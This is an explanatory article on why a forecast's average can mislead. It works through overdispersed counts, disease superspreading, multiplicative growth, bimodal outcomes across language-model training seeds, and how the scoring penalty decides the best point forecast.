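# Forecasting the average and forecasting the whole range of outcomes

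## What does a forecast of the average say, and what does it leave out?

Forecasting means predicting an uncertain quantity, such as the number of earthquakes in a region next year, the height of a river in flood, or the number of people one infected traveller will infect. Statisticians treat such a quantity as random, meaning that it has several possible values, each with its own probability. A forecaster can report a single number, usually the average, or the probabilities themselves. The choice matters little when outcomes barely vary, but when they vary a great deal, a single number leaves out most of what a user would want to know.

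The expected value, also called the mean or average, is the sum of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For a roll of a fair die, it is 3.5, which no single roll can produce. The variance measures spread as the average squared distance between the outcome and the expected value, and is about 2.9 for the die. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 1.7 and has the same units as the outcome. A quantile is the value that the outcome stays at or below with a stated probability. The die's 0.5 quantile, or median, is 3, because half of all rolls are 3 or lower.

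A point forecast gives one number for the outcome, such as 3.5 for the next roll of a fair die. A predictive distribution gives a probability to every possible value or range of values, which for the die is one sixth for each face. *Probabilistic forecasting* (Gneiting and Katzfuß, 2014) describes the forecaster's aim as a predictive distribution that is as narrow as possible while its probabilities still agree with what happens. Anyone who has the predictive distribution can calculate its mean, variance and quantiles, but the mean alone is not enough to recover the distribution. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a risk manager who has a point forecast of daily returns and, however accurate it is, cannot use it to work out the probability that losses over five days will exceed 5%.

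### One expected count, two very different futures

Hazard forecasters often divide a map into cells and estimate how many events to expect in each one over some period. Suppose one cell has an expected count of 2 for the coming year.

The textbook choice for such a count is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a fixed rate. If *m* is the mean, the probability of exactly *n* events is

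$$P(N=n)=\frac{m^{n}e^{-m}}{n!}.$$

The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its mean, so here it is also 2. The chance of no events is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. The chance of ten or more is about 0.005%, or roughly one year in twenty thousand.

The negative binomial distribution has a second parameter, *k*, that sets the spread separately from the mean:

$$P(N=n)=\frac{\Gamma(k+n)}{\Gamma(k)\,n!}\left(\frac{k}{k+m}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{m}{k+m}\right)^{n}.$$

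Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-whole numbers. Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, gives the variance as *m*(1 + *m*/*k*). A smaller *k* gives a wider spread, and as *k* grows without limit the distribution approaches the Poisson. With a mean of 2 and *k* = 0.1, the variance is 2 × 21 = 42. The chance of no events is $(0.1/2.1)^{0.1}$, or about 74%, and the chance of ten or more is about 6%, or one year in sixteen.

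A forecast of two events per cell gives the correct average for both distributions. But a hundred of the Poisson cells would include about 14 empty ones and almost certainly none with ten or more events. A hundred of the negative binomial cells would include about 74 empty ones and about six with ten or more events, and those six would hold on average nearly 140 of the 200 events expected in total. Staffing every cell for two events would work tolerably well if the counts were Poisson. If they were negative binomial, it would leave crews idle in most cells and far too few people in the handful where most of the events happen.

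A *k* of 0.1 is plausible for an infectious disease. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* put *k* at about 0.1 for the number of people infected by one case, given a mean of between 2 and 3. *Superspreading of SARS-CoV-2*, a review that pooled 9,591 index cases, estimated a higher *k* of 0.27 and a mean of 0.88. In those data, 67% of cases infected nobody. A negative binomial distribution with the review's *k* and mean puts that share at 68%, while a Poisson distribution with the same mean puts it at 41%.

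Earthquake counts are also overdispersed: they vary more than counts from a Poisson distribution with the same mean would, largely because big shocks set off aftershocks. Kagan (2016), in *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing*, analysed a worldwide catalogue of earthquakes of magnitude 5 and above from 1969 to 2014. The daily count had a mean of 3.5 and a variance of 17.9, about five times the variance of a Poisson distribution with that mean.

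Adding the variance to the forecast helps, but the mean and variance together still don't determine how likely each outcome is. For example, a cell might have 23 events with probability 2/23 and otherwise none. Its mean is 2 and its variance is 42, the same as for the negative binomial cell, but it is empty 91% of the time and can never have one event or twelve. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) makes this point about rival statistical models, which can agree on mean and variance and still place their probability on entirely different values.

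### How much of the spread could better information remove?

Some of the spread in a forecast reflects what the forecaster has not found out. The rest would remain even if the forecaster knew the process exactly. The law of total variance gives a way to separate them. Let *Z* stand for something that the forecaster might learn before the outcome arrives. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(N)=\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(N\mid Z)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[N\mid Z]\big).$$

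The term $\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Var}(N\mid Z)]$ is the average variance that would remain if the forecaster learned *Z*. The term $\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[N\mid Z])$ is the variance of the expected value of *N* as *Z* changes, and learning *Z* removes it.

Lloyd-Smith simulated the negative binomial cell by drawing a rate at random from a gamma distribution, a family of distributions over positive numbers, and then drawing a Poisson count with that rate. Once the rate is known, the variance of the count equals the rate, which averages 2. The rates themselves have variance $m^2/k = 4/0.1 = 40$, so the total variance is 2 + 40 = 42. About half of the rates fall below 0.01, and a small number of very high ones pull the mean up to 2.

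Suppose each cell keeps the same rate from year to year, and a long enough record would reveal it. A forecaster with that record would replace the forecast of 2 in every cell with that cell's own rate, such as 0.01 in one and 25 in another. Then 40 of the 42 units of variance would be reducible, and only the Poisson scatter around each known rate would remain.

Suppose instead that each cell gets a new random rate every year, through causes that nobody can observe beforehand. The formula and the forecast are the same as before, but even a forecaster who knows the gamma distribution and its parameters perfectly can't reduce the variance below 42.

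Researchers in machine learning usually call the reducible part epistemic and the irreducible part aleatoric. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising the split in 2018 for a class of models with hidden variables, where the model's unknown parameters take the place of *Z*. Researchers have since criticised the labels, and the pair of worlds above shows why. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource, such as more data. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, notes that if no model of the chosen type could remove an error, one school would call the error irreducible, while another would call it reducible because a better type of model exists. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) cites Baan and colleagues, who had earlier observed that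 where an uncertainty comes from and whether it can be reduced are separate questions.

The critics have a point. In forecasting, the resource is the information a forecaster could obtain before the outcome occurs. Spread in the outcomes is reducible if that information would remove it, and irreducible if it would remain even with exact knowledge of the process. A better forecast of the mean does not reduce irreducible spread.

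That last claim is easy to check in the worked example. Take the world of yearly fresh rates and a forecaster who knows everything there is to know. The forecast is 2, and 2 is the true mean. The typical miss, measured by the standard deviation, is still 6.5 events. For a Poisson cell with an equally perfect forecast it is 1.4. Nothing in the number 2 allows a user to tell which of these applies, and a user who has to guess will probably fall back on the Poisson. The cost of that guess depends on how much irreducible spread there really is:

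| True distribution (mean 2) | Variance | Chance of no events | Chance of ten or more | Times the Poisson chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 2 | 0.14 | 0.005% | 1 |
| Negative binomial, *k* = 10 | 2.4 | 0.16 | 0.04% | 8 |
| Negative binomial, *k* = 1 | 6 | 0.33 | 1.7% | 370 |
| Negative binomial, *k* = 0.1 | 42 | 0.74 | 6% | 1,350 |

At *k* = 10 the mean is a fair summary for most purposes. At *k* = 0.1 the most likely result is zero, which a user who assumed a Poisson distribution would get wrong. That user would also underestimate the chance of ten or more events by a factor of more than a thousand. As *k* falls further, that chance eventually drops. At *k* = 0.01 it is about 2.5%, because 95% of cells are empty, although the variance is 402. The mean then comes from fewer and much larger clusters, so a forecast of two events is still a poor guide to what will happen.

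### An interval for the mean and an interval for the outcome

Forecasters often attach a range to their number, and its meaning depends on which kind it is. A confidence interval for the mean shows how precisely they have estimated the average. A prediction interval is meant to contain the outcome itself with a stated probability. The two are easy to confuse because both give a lower and an upper limit around the same central figure.

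Suppose a forecaster has *n* independent years of counts from the cell, and the counts average exactly 2. If σ² is the variance of a single year's count, the variance of the average is σ²/*n*, and a 95% confidence interval for the mean runs roughly from $2-1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ to $2+1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The prediction interval is the shortest range starting at zero that has at least a 95% probability of containing next year's count, assuming the distribution is known.

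| Years of record | Poisson: interval for the mean | Poisson: interval for next year's count | Negative binomial: interval for the mean | Negative binomial: interval for next year's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.7 to 2.3 | 0 to 5 | 0.7 to 3.3 | 0 to 12 |
| 10,000 | 1.97 to 2.03 | 0 to 5 | 1.87 to 2.13 | 0 to 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.997 to 2.003 | 0 to 5 | 1.987 to 2.013 | 0 to 12 |

With a million years of records, a forecaster would know the mean of the negative binomial cell to within about a hundredth of an event (1.99 to 2.01). Next year's count could still easily be 0 or 12, and about one year in ninety would bring more than 30 events. A reader who mistook that interval for the range of likely outcomes would be badly misled, even though it is correct for the mean.

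The arithmetic behind the table follows the same split as before. A prediction interval, as Weisstein, in *Prediction Interval*, puts it, covers both the uncertainty in the estimated parameters and the random variation of the future observation. When the mean is the only thing the forecaster has to estimate, the variance of the gap between next year's count and the estimated mean is

$$\sigma^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

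More data shrinks σ²/*n* towards zero but does not change σ². For the negative binomial cell, their sum is 42.42 after a hundred years of data and 42.004 after ten thousand.

Widely scattered outcomes are harder to predict one at a time, and the formula shows that they also make the average slower to learn. After a hundred years, uncertainty about the mean contributes a variance of 0.02 in the Poisson cell and 0.42 in the negative binomial cell. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) says that the variance of the noise has nothing to do with epistemic uncertainty. That holds in its own example, where the uncertainty about the model's parameters is already given, but a forecaster has to learn the parameters from noisy outcomes.

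Real forecasters do not know the distribution in advance either, and have to estimate *k* along with the mean. Lloyd-Smith tested how well this works by simulating 10,000 data sets for each of many combinations of mean, *k* and sample size, with between 10 and 300 counts in each set. Estimates of *k* from small samples tended to be too high, which made the fitted distribution too narrow, but they moved towards the true value as the samples grew. When the simulated records left out some of the zeros, as happens when health officials never hear of the patients who infected nobody, the estimates stayed too high however large the sample was.

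## Why can actual outcomes look nothing like their average?

The counts in the negative binomial cell were widely scattered because its formula contained a small *k*. In real processes, more specific mechanisms produce that kind of scatter. Growth may compound from one period to the next, one event may set off others, or a process may settle into one of two distinct end states. The average falls in a different place relative to the outcomes in each case, so a user who relies on it makes a different error.

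### Growth that multiplies

In one simple game, a player starts with a stake of 1, and in each round a fair coin flip multiplies the whole stake by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is 1.05. Because the rounds are independent, the expected stake after *n* rounds is $1.05^n$, or about 131 after 100 rounds.

Most people who play it for long lose nearly everything. If *w* is the number of winning rounds, the stake after *n* rounds is

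$$X_n=1.5^{w}\,0.6^{\,n-w}.$$

The most likely number of wins in 100 rounds is 50. A win and a loss together multiply the stake by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so 50 wins and 50 losses leave $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, of the original stake, which is also the median outcome. A player needs at least 56 wins to finish ahead, which has a probability of about 14%. Only about 1% of players get the 62 or more wins needed to beat the mean.

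| Rounds | Mean stake | Median stake | Chance of finishing ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 0.014% |

The mean is correct, but it depends on extremely lucky players. More than half of the 131 comes from players with 71 or more wins. Only about one player in 62,000 does that well, and 71 wins turn a stake of 1 into roughly 1.2 million.

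The multiplication causes this, not the odds. Suppose each round instead added 0.5 to the stake or took away 0.4, and the player could go into debt. Those are the same gains and losses as in the opening round of the original game. After 100 rounds the mean and the median would both be 6, and 86% of players would finish ahead. Sums of many independent gains and losses spread out fairly evenly around their mean. In a product, only the logarithm behaves that way, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The logarithm of the multiplier averages

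$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 1.5+\ln 0.6)\approx-0.053,$$

so a typical stake shrinks by about 5% a round while the expected stake grows by 5% a round.

The physicist Sidney Redner showed in *Random Multiplicative Processes* (1990) that the ratio of the mean to the most probable value in processes of this kind grows exponentially with the number of factors. In the game above, the ratio is about 25,000 after 100 rounds.

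Redner also explained why simulation gives a poor estimate of the mean. With few simulated paths, their average is near the most probable value, and it rises to the true mean only when the simulation is large enough to include the very rare paths. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation of the stake is about 600,000, so a forecaster would need about two billion simulated players to estimate the mean with a standard error of 10%. An estimate from a thousand players would usually be well under half the true mean.

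Analysts often approximate a product of many random factors with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve. This fits the bulk of the outcomes well, but Redner showed that it gives the wrong mean, because the mean depends on the far tail. For this game, the matching lognormal puts the mean after 100 rounds at 186 instead of 131. After 1,000 rounds, it is too high by a factor of 32.

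Biologists met the same problem earlier. Lewontin and Cohen, in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment* (1969), studied populations whose growth factor changes at random each generation. They found that the expected size can grow without limit while the probability of extinction approaches 1. The expected size grows according to the arithmetic mean of the growth factors, which is 1.05 in the game, but the typical size changes according to their geometric mean, which is $\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}$, or about 0.95.

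Suppose a population of 1,000 animals has the same two growth factors as the game. After 100 generations, its expected size is about 131,000, but its median size is 5, and there is a 38% chance that its calculated size is below one animal. After 1,000 generations, that chance is 99.9%, although the expected size is astronomically large. These percentages understate the risk of extinction because the calculation lets populations recover after falling below one animal. A conservation agency that saw only the forecast of 131,000 would think the species was thriving.

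With multiplicative growth, the mean is far above the typical outcome, and the gap widens the further ahead we forecast. Better knowledge of the odds wouldn't close the gap, because the odds in this example are already known exactly.

### Chains in which one case leads to others

Infections also multiply, but cases come in whole numbers, and a chain of infection that falls to zero cases cannot restart. Epidemiologists summarise the growth with the basic reproduction number, R₀, the mean number of people one case infects when everybody is susceptible. The number infected varies from case to case, and its distribution is called the offspring distribution.

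Lloyd-Smith and colleagues argued in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (2005) that R₀ can hide large differences between individuals. They gave each infected person an individual reproductive number, ν, the average number of people that someone with the same biology and circumstances would infect. In their model, the number the person actually infects is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean ν.

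If ν is the same for everybody, the offspring distribution is Poisson. Many standard epidemic models instead assume that people recover at a constant rate, so some stay infectious much longer than others. ν then follows an exponential distribution, and the offspring distribution is negative binomial with *k* = 1. Drawing ν from a gamma distribution, as in the simulated cell earlier, covers both cases and allows any other *k*.

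The value of *k* has a large effect on whether an outbreak happens at all. Let *q* be the probability that a chain started by one case eventually dies out. For that to happen, every person infected by the first case must start a chain that also dies out. If the first case infects *n* people and their chains are independent, the probability is $q^n$. Averaging over the offspring distribution gives

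$$q=\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}P(N=n)\,q^{n}=\left(1+\frac{R_0}{k}(1-q)\right)^{-k}.$$

The value *q* = 1 always solves this equation. If R₀ is 1 or less, *q* = 1 is the only solution between 0 and 1, and every chain ends. If R₀ is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which is the extinction probability.

We can find *q* by substituting *q* = 0 into the right-hand side, then substituting each result back in until the number settles. With R₀ = 3 and *k* = 0.16, the results are 0.62, 0.72, 0.74, 0.75 and 0.76. The first is the probability that the first case infects nobody, the second is the probability that the chain has ended by the second generation, and the rest give the same probability for later generations.

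| Offspring distribution (R₀ = 3) | First case infects nobody | Chain eventually dies out | Mean cases in fifth generation | Mean cases in fifth generation if the chain is still going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson (*k* infinite) | 5% | 6% | 243 | 258 |
| Negative binomial, *k* = 1 | 25% | 33% | 243 | 364 |
| Negative binomial, *k* = 0.16 | 62% | 76% | 243 | about 1,000 |

The expected number of cases is the same in every row: 3, 9, 27, 81 and then 243. For the Poisson distribution, 243 is a reasonable guide to the fifth generation, because nearly all chains survive and the surviving chains average 258 cases. With *k* = 0.16, 243 is a poor guide, because about three quarters of the chains have no cases left by then and the rest average about 1,000.

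If a country's first few cases lead nowhere, its health agency should consider that this may just be luck. With *k* = 0.16, a single imported case has a 24% chance of starting a lasting outbreak, but ten independent importations have a 93% chance of starting at least one. The calculation applies only to the early stage, before immunity and countermeasures slow the spread.

Lloyd-Smith and colleagues obtained the *k* of 0.16, along with a mean of 1.63, by fitting the model to contact-tracing records from the 2003 SARS outbreak in Singapore. Records from Beijing gave a lower mean, 0.94, and almost the same *k*, 0.17. Under the Singapore fit, about 73% of cases had an individual reproductive number below 1, and about 6% had one above 8.

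For COVID-19, *k* was harder to measure at first because few countries had published detailed contact tracing. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* instead inferred *k* from the size of outbreaks in different countries on 27 February 2020. Kuwait had reported 43 imported cases and no local ones, and the United States had 56 imported and 2 local. But South Korea had 17 imported cases and 605 known local ones, and Italy had 3 imported and 121 local.

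The study calculated how likely each country's total would be under a branching model with a given R₀ and *k*. It treated an outbreak as finished if the country had gone seven days without a new case. For the other countries, it assumed only that the final outbreak would be at least as large as the current count. This gave the *k* of about 0.1 mentioned earlier. With R₀ fixed at 2.5, the 95% credible interval for *k* (a range holding 95% of the probability, given the data and the model) was 0.05 to 0.2. At a *k* of 0.1, about 10% of cases cause 80% of infections.

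The researchers also tried a Poisson model, which fitted the same counts much worse. It could account for the many countries with little local spread only if R₀ was between 0.95 and 1.2, but other evidence pointed to 2 or 3. A forecaster who assumes too narrow a distribution can therefore get the mean wrong as well.

Country totals are rough data, however, because countries differed in how well they tested and isolated travellers, which could make transmission look more uneven than it was. The study's simulations suggested that underreporting did not explain the result, but later estimates have been less extreme. *A Bayesian modelling framework with model comparison for epidemics with super-spreading* estimated *k* at 0.32 for a 2020 outbreak in Southland, New Zealand, and 0.41 for a 2021 outbreak in Auckland, with wide intervals around both.

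For comparison, *A Bayesian modelling framework with model comparison for epidemics with super-spreading* cites an earlier contact-tracing estimate of 0.29 for New Zealand. The difference matters less than it might seem. With R₀ at 2.5, a single introduction dies out 86% of the time if *k* is 0.1 and 67% of the time if *k* is 0.3, but only 11% of the time under a Poisson distribution.

Recent measles data from North America show the same unevenness. In *Measles Update*, Mathis, Raines and colleagues (2025) described US cases reported to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) between 1 January and 17 April 2025. Travellers brought in 48 cases from abroad. Only 15 of those led to any further cases, although measles is among the most contagious diseases known. Over the same weeks, one outbreak centred on Gaines County in Texas reached 654 cases, 82% of the national total. Investigators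 never traced its source, so it can't be matched to any of the 48 importations. The outbreak had reached 762 cases by the time it ended in August, according to *Characteristics of Patients Hospitalized with Measles During an Outbreak*.

Other countries have traced very large outbreaks to a single arrival. One in Israel grew to about 3,200 cases, according to Yuji, Yuji and Adachi (2026) in *Importation-Driven Measles Resurgence and the Fragility of Elimination, Japan, 2024–2026*. Canada's large outbreak of 2024 and 2025 also began with an imported case, according to *Measles Outbreaks and Implications for Patients Receiving Stem Cell or Cellular Therapies*, although measles outbreaks there usually die out.

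The average outbreak size is therefore a poor guide to the size of a typical outbreak. *Epidemiological review on the resurgence of measles outbreaks in Canada* found 80 outbreaks between January 1999 and October 2025, with 7,455 cases, or an average of 93 per outbreak. The outbreak that began in 2024 accounted for 5,078 of those cases, and without it the average falls to 30. In the United States, CDC (2026) counted 48 outbreaks and 2,066 outbreak-associated cases in 2025, or about 43 per outbreak. Yet CDC says most US outbreaks involve six people or fewer, usually in one household.

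Only part of this spread is luck. Mathis and colleagues note that about 90% of US outbreaks with 50 or more cases between 2001 and 2023 occurred in close-knit communities with low vaccination coverage. A forecaster who knew where an infected traveller was going, and how many people there were vaccinated, could remove part of the variance. The SARS and COVID-19 estimates of *k* are ambiguous in the same way, because they combine differences between people with differences between the places where they were.

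Large variation also matters for diseases that cannot sustain themselves. *Transmission dynamics of Nipah virus in Bangladesh and India, 2001–2026* estimated a mean of 0.43 infections per case and a *k* of 0.04. With a mean below 1, every chain of transmission eventually ends. A negative binomial distribution with those values implies that 91% of cases infect nobody and the other 9% infect an average of between four and five people each. A hospital that planned for 0.43 infections per patient would underestimate how many people that 9% infect.

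The mean number of people one case infects is higher than the typical number, which is zero when *k* is small. Once outbreaks have had time to grow, their mean size is larger than the many chains that have ended and smaller than the few that have become large.

### Training runs that succeed or fail

The outcomes of some processes fall into two groups even when nothing spreads or compounds from one case to the next. Language model training is one example. It starts from random initial weights and presents the data in a random order, and a number called the random seed determines both. Two runs with the same data, model size and settings but different seeds produce different models.

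Developers rarely see how much outcomes differ, because training is expensive and they usually train one model at each size. When they compare these single models, performance on some tests stays flat as size increases, then jumps at a particular size. Researchers call abilities that appear this way emergent, and they disagree about whether the jumps are real or come from scoring methods that give no credit for nearly correct answers.

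Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, looked at the variation between seeds instead. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At each model size they trained 200 copies that differed only in their seed. For a second task, counting from one number to another, they trained 250 copies at each size.

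On the addition task, the smallest models all failed at the longer length. Once models had three layers, or two attention heads (components that select which earlier parts of the text to use) in each layer, the runs abruptly split into high and low scores, with few in between. As the models grew further, the proportion of successful runs rose gradually.

That gradual change can look sudden to someone who trains one model at each size. A single run often lands near the most common score, which jumps when successes start to outnumber failures. The average over all seeds climbs more smoothly. On the counting task, one seed's score jumped sharply as model size increased, while another's rose in nearly a straight line with identical data and settings.

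A little algebra shows why the average describes neither group. If a fraction *p* of runs succeed with average score *s* and the rest fail with average score *f*, then the mean score is

$$ps+(1-p)f,$$

and the gap between the groups alone contributes $p(1-p)(s-f)^2$ to the variance. Suppose 70% of runs score 100% and 30% score zero. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation is 46 percentage points, but no run scores anywhere near 70%. A team that trained three models would have a 34% chance of seeing three successes and no sign of the failures.

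Real runs came close to that pattern on a test of English grammar. The models had to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question starts with "Does", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb starts with "Doesn't". The question examples in the training data fitted both the correct rule and this one, so a model could learn either. The test used only sentences where the two rules gave different answers.

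Zhao and colleagues trained 80 seeds for each version of this task. The three-layer models formed a single group that scored around 70%, so an average fairly described a typical run. Most six-layer models scored 100%, and some scored zero. An average would hide the most important difference between the two sizes, which is that the smaller models applied neither rule consistently, while the larger ones had usually learned one rule or the other completely.

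The researchers also varied the share of training sentences whose structure favoured the correct rule. When that share reached 10%, average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80%, but individual seeds scored either zero or between 80% and 100%. Even when that share was 100%, some seeds learned the wrong rule.

Repeating the full training of a large language model 80 times would cost far too much, so the team instead took Qwen2.5, a family of existing open models, and replaced the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer with random values. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. They used 80 random restarts for each combination of data and model size in the main comparison.

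For the version with 0.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the spread of scores depended on the share of exam questions in the training data. At 5%, most models scored near zero. At 10%, one group still scored near zero while another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 models scored around or above 25%, the expected score from guessing randomly among four options. The version with 1.5 billion parameters reached that level consistently with 10% exam data.

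The addition and grammar experiments are better evidence than the exam result that whole training runs can split into separate groups, because they trained every model from scratch. The exam experiment only restarted two layers of a trained model, which is a much smaller change. A model could also score 25% on the exam without knowing the subject, as long as it answered in the required form. The split was therefore mainly between models that had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question and models that had not, although some in the upper group had also recovered a little knowledge.

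The two groups still appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured loss, a continuous penalty that is higher when a model gives less probability to the correct answer. This matters because the original scoring could have created the split. It counted a 40-digit sum with one wrong digit as a complete failure, so small differences between models could look large. A statistical test for more than one peak confirmed the split in both the exam and grammar experiments. By contrast, the loss on ordinary training text had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds. A forecaster could therefore predict average training loss quite well and still not know whether the next model would have a particular skill.

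Averaging over seeds can even make models appear to get worse as they get larger. On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as the researchers made the models wider, but accuracy among runs that scored above 50% improved throughout. The average dipped because runs became less likely to succeed, and a developer who saw only the average might have looked for the wrong problem.

When one seed learns a skill and another misses it, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to attention heads. The study used Pythia, a set of language models whose developers saved copies at many points during training. It covered five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

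One test showed a model the numbers 1 to 9, followed by 1 to 8, and checked whether it predicted 9 next. All ten seeds could do this by the end of training at 160 million and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never learned it. The models that learned it did so at very different times, with larger models learning it earlier on average. In any one model, the probability of the correct answer stayed very low and then rose abruptly between one saved copy and the next. The average of ten such models would rise gradually, even though no single model improved that way.

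The jumps coincided with changes in a few attention heads. In the number test, one head learned to look at the previous item and another learned to copy from the earlier sequence. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first saved copy of the model that could do a task and inserted them into the copy saved just before it. Doing this for up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. This is stronger evidence than timing alone because it shows that the earlier copy lacked little else.

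Finding the right pattern appears to be a kind of search. The researchers trained other small models on artificial tasks where they knew which earlier positions mattered. When they pushed the attention heads towards those positions, the models learned quickly and smoothly. Without that help, the models could make no progress for thousands of steps and then improve suddenly, and models trained from different seeds learned parts of the task in different orders. Longer inputs made the search harder, while more heads made it easier. The researchers think extra heads help because each one searches separately and so adds another chance of finding the pattern.

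For skills like these, the mean lies between two clusters, where few or no runs fall. A useful forecast would give the probability that a run succeeds and the score to expect if it does. It is still unclear how far this extends to the largest models, because Baherwani and colleagues tested only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and nobody can afford to train hundreds of copies of the largest models.

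## Which single number should a forecast give, and when is the average enough?

A shop has to order a specific quantity, a power company has to offer a specific amount of electricity, and a finance ministry has to put one figure in its budget. Their forecasters have to reduce a predictive distribution to one number, even if the distribution has a long tail or two separate peaks. The mean is the usual choice, but the median or another quantile is sometimes better, depending on the consequences of a forecast error.

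### How the penalty decides the best number

A scoring function is a rule that penalises a point forecast once the outcome arrives. Let *x* be the forecast, *Y* the outcome and *m* the mean of *Y*. The most common scoring function is squared error, $(x-Y)^2$. Writing $x-Y$ as $(x-m)+(m-Y)$, squaring it and averaging over the outcomes gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-Y)^2\big]=(x-m)^2+\operatorname{Var}(Y).$$

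The cross term disappears because $m-Y$ averages zero, which leaves $(x-m)^2$ plus the variance of $Y$. The forecaster can't change the variance but can make $(x-m)^2$ zero by choosing $x = m$. The mean therefore has the lowest expected squared error for any distribution with finite variance. This is why a weather model trained on squared error learns to predict averages.

Pinball loss charges different rates for missing low and missing high. For a chosen number α between 0 and 1,

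$$L_\alpha(x,Y)=\begin{cases}\alpha\,(Y-x) & \text{if } Y>x,\\ (1-\alpha)(x-Y) & \text{if } Y\le x.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the forecaster raises *x* by a tiny amount δ. The penalty falls by αδ if the outcome is above *x*, and rises by (1 − α)δ if it is not. The expected change is

$$\delta\big[(1-\alpha)P(Y\le x)-\alpha P(Y>x)\big]=\delta\big[P(Y\le x)-\alpha\big].$$

Raising the forecast $x$ lowers the expected penalty until $P(Y\le x)$ reaches α, so the best forecast is the α quantile. With α = 0.9, the penalty for a forecast that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. The outcome then exceeds the best forecast one time in ten.

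Absolute error, $|x-Y|$, is twice the pinball loss at α = 0.5, so the best forecast under absolute error is the median.

For the cell with an expected count of 2, the choice between the mean and the median hardly matters if the counts are Poisson, because both are 2. If the counts are negative binomial with *k* = 0.1, the median is 0, since 74% of such cells are empty. A forecast of 0 then has an average absolute error of 2.0, compared with 3.1 for a forecast of 2. But forecasting the true mean of 2 gives a lower average squared error, 42 compared with 46 for a forecast of 0.

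Absolute error has the same effect on forecasts for slow-selling goods. Suppose a shop sells one unit of an item every two days on average, and daily sales follow a Poisson distribution. It sells none on 61% of days, so the median is zero. Forecasting zero gives an average absolute error of 0.5, while forecasting the mean of half a unit gives 0.61. Software that minimises absolute error would therefore predict zero sales every day. If the shop stocked a thousand such items, the forecasts would add up to zero, but customers would buy about 500 units a day.

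The total is wrong because medians do not generally add up. Over a week the same item has median sales of 3, but its seven daily medians sum to 0. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022) makes this point about retailers, who forecast by product, region and chain and usually want the forecasts at these levels to agree. Its example has two skewed series, each with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.68. The mean of their total is 4 however they are related. The median of the total is 3.67 if they are uncorrelated, 3.42 if they tend to rise and fall together and 3.83 if they tend to move in opposite directions. The two medians sum to 3.36. A retailer that needs its forecasts to add up should therefore ask for means and score them with squared error.

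### An expert who loses to a pessimist

The wrong penalty can also make a good forecaster look worse than a careless one. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated the daily value of a volatile asset for 100,000 days. Each day's value was the square of a normally distributed number with mean zero and variance $\sigma_t^2$, so its expected value was also $\sigma_t^2$. The variance changed from day to day according to

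$$\sigma_t^2=0.20\,Y_{t-1}+0.75\,\sigma_{t-1}^2+0.05,$$

where $Y_{t-1}$ is the previous day's value. Large values therefore tended to follow large values, and the long-run average was 1.

Gneiting compared three imaginary forecasters who predicted the next day's value. The statistician knew the process and always gave the true mean, $\sigma_t^2$. The optimist always said 5 and the pessimist always said 0.05. Gneiting scored them on squared error, absolute error, absolute percentage error (the miss divided by the outcome) and relative error (the miss divided by the forecast). He then added "Mr. Bayes", who had the statistician's knowledge and also knew in advance which penalty would apply, so he could choose the best number for it.

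| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Of the first three forecasters, the statistician scores best only on squared error. The pessimist scores best on absolute error and absolute percentage error, and the optimist scores best on relative error, although neither looked at any data.

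The pessimist beats the statistician on absolute error because the distribution is skewed. On a day when the mean is 1, the median is only 0.455, because a few very high values pull the mean up. The value falls below the mean 68% of the time. The statistician's forecast of 1 is 0.545 above the median, and the pessimist's forecast of 0.05 is 0.405 below it. The statistician's expected absolute error that day is 0.968, slightly higher than the pessimist's 0.962. Mr. Bayes forecasts the median, which has a lower expected absolute error than either of their forecasts.

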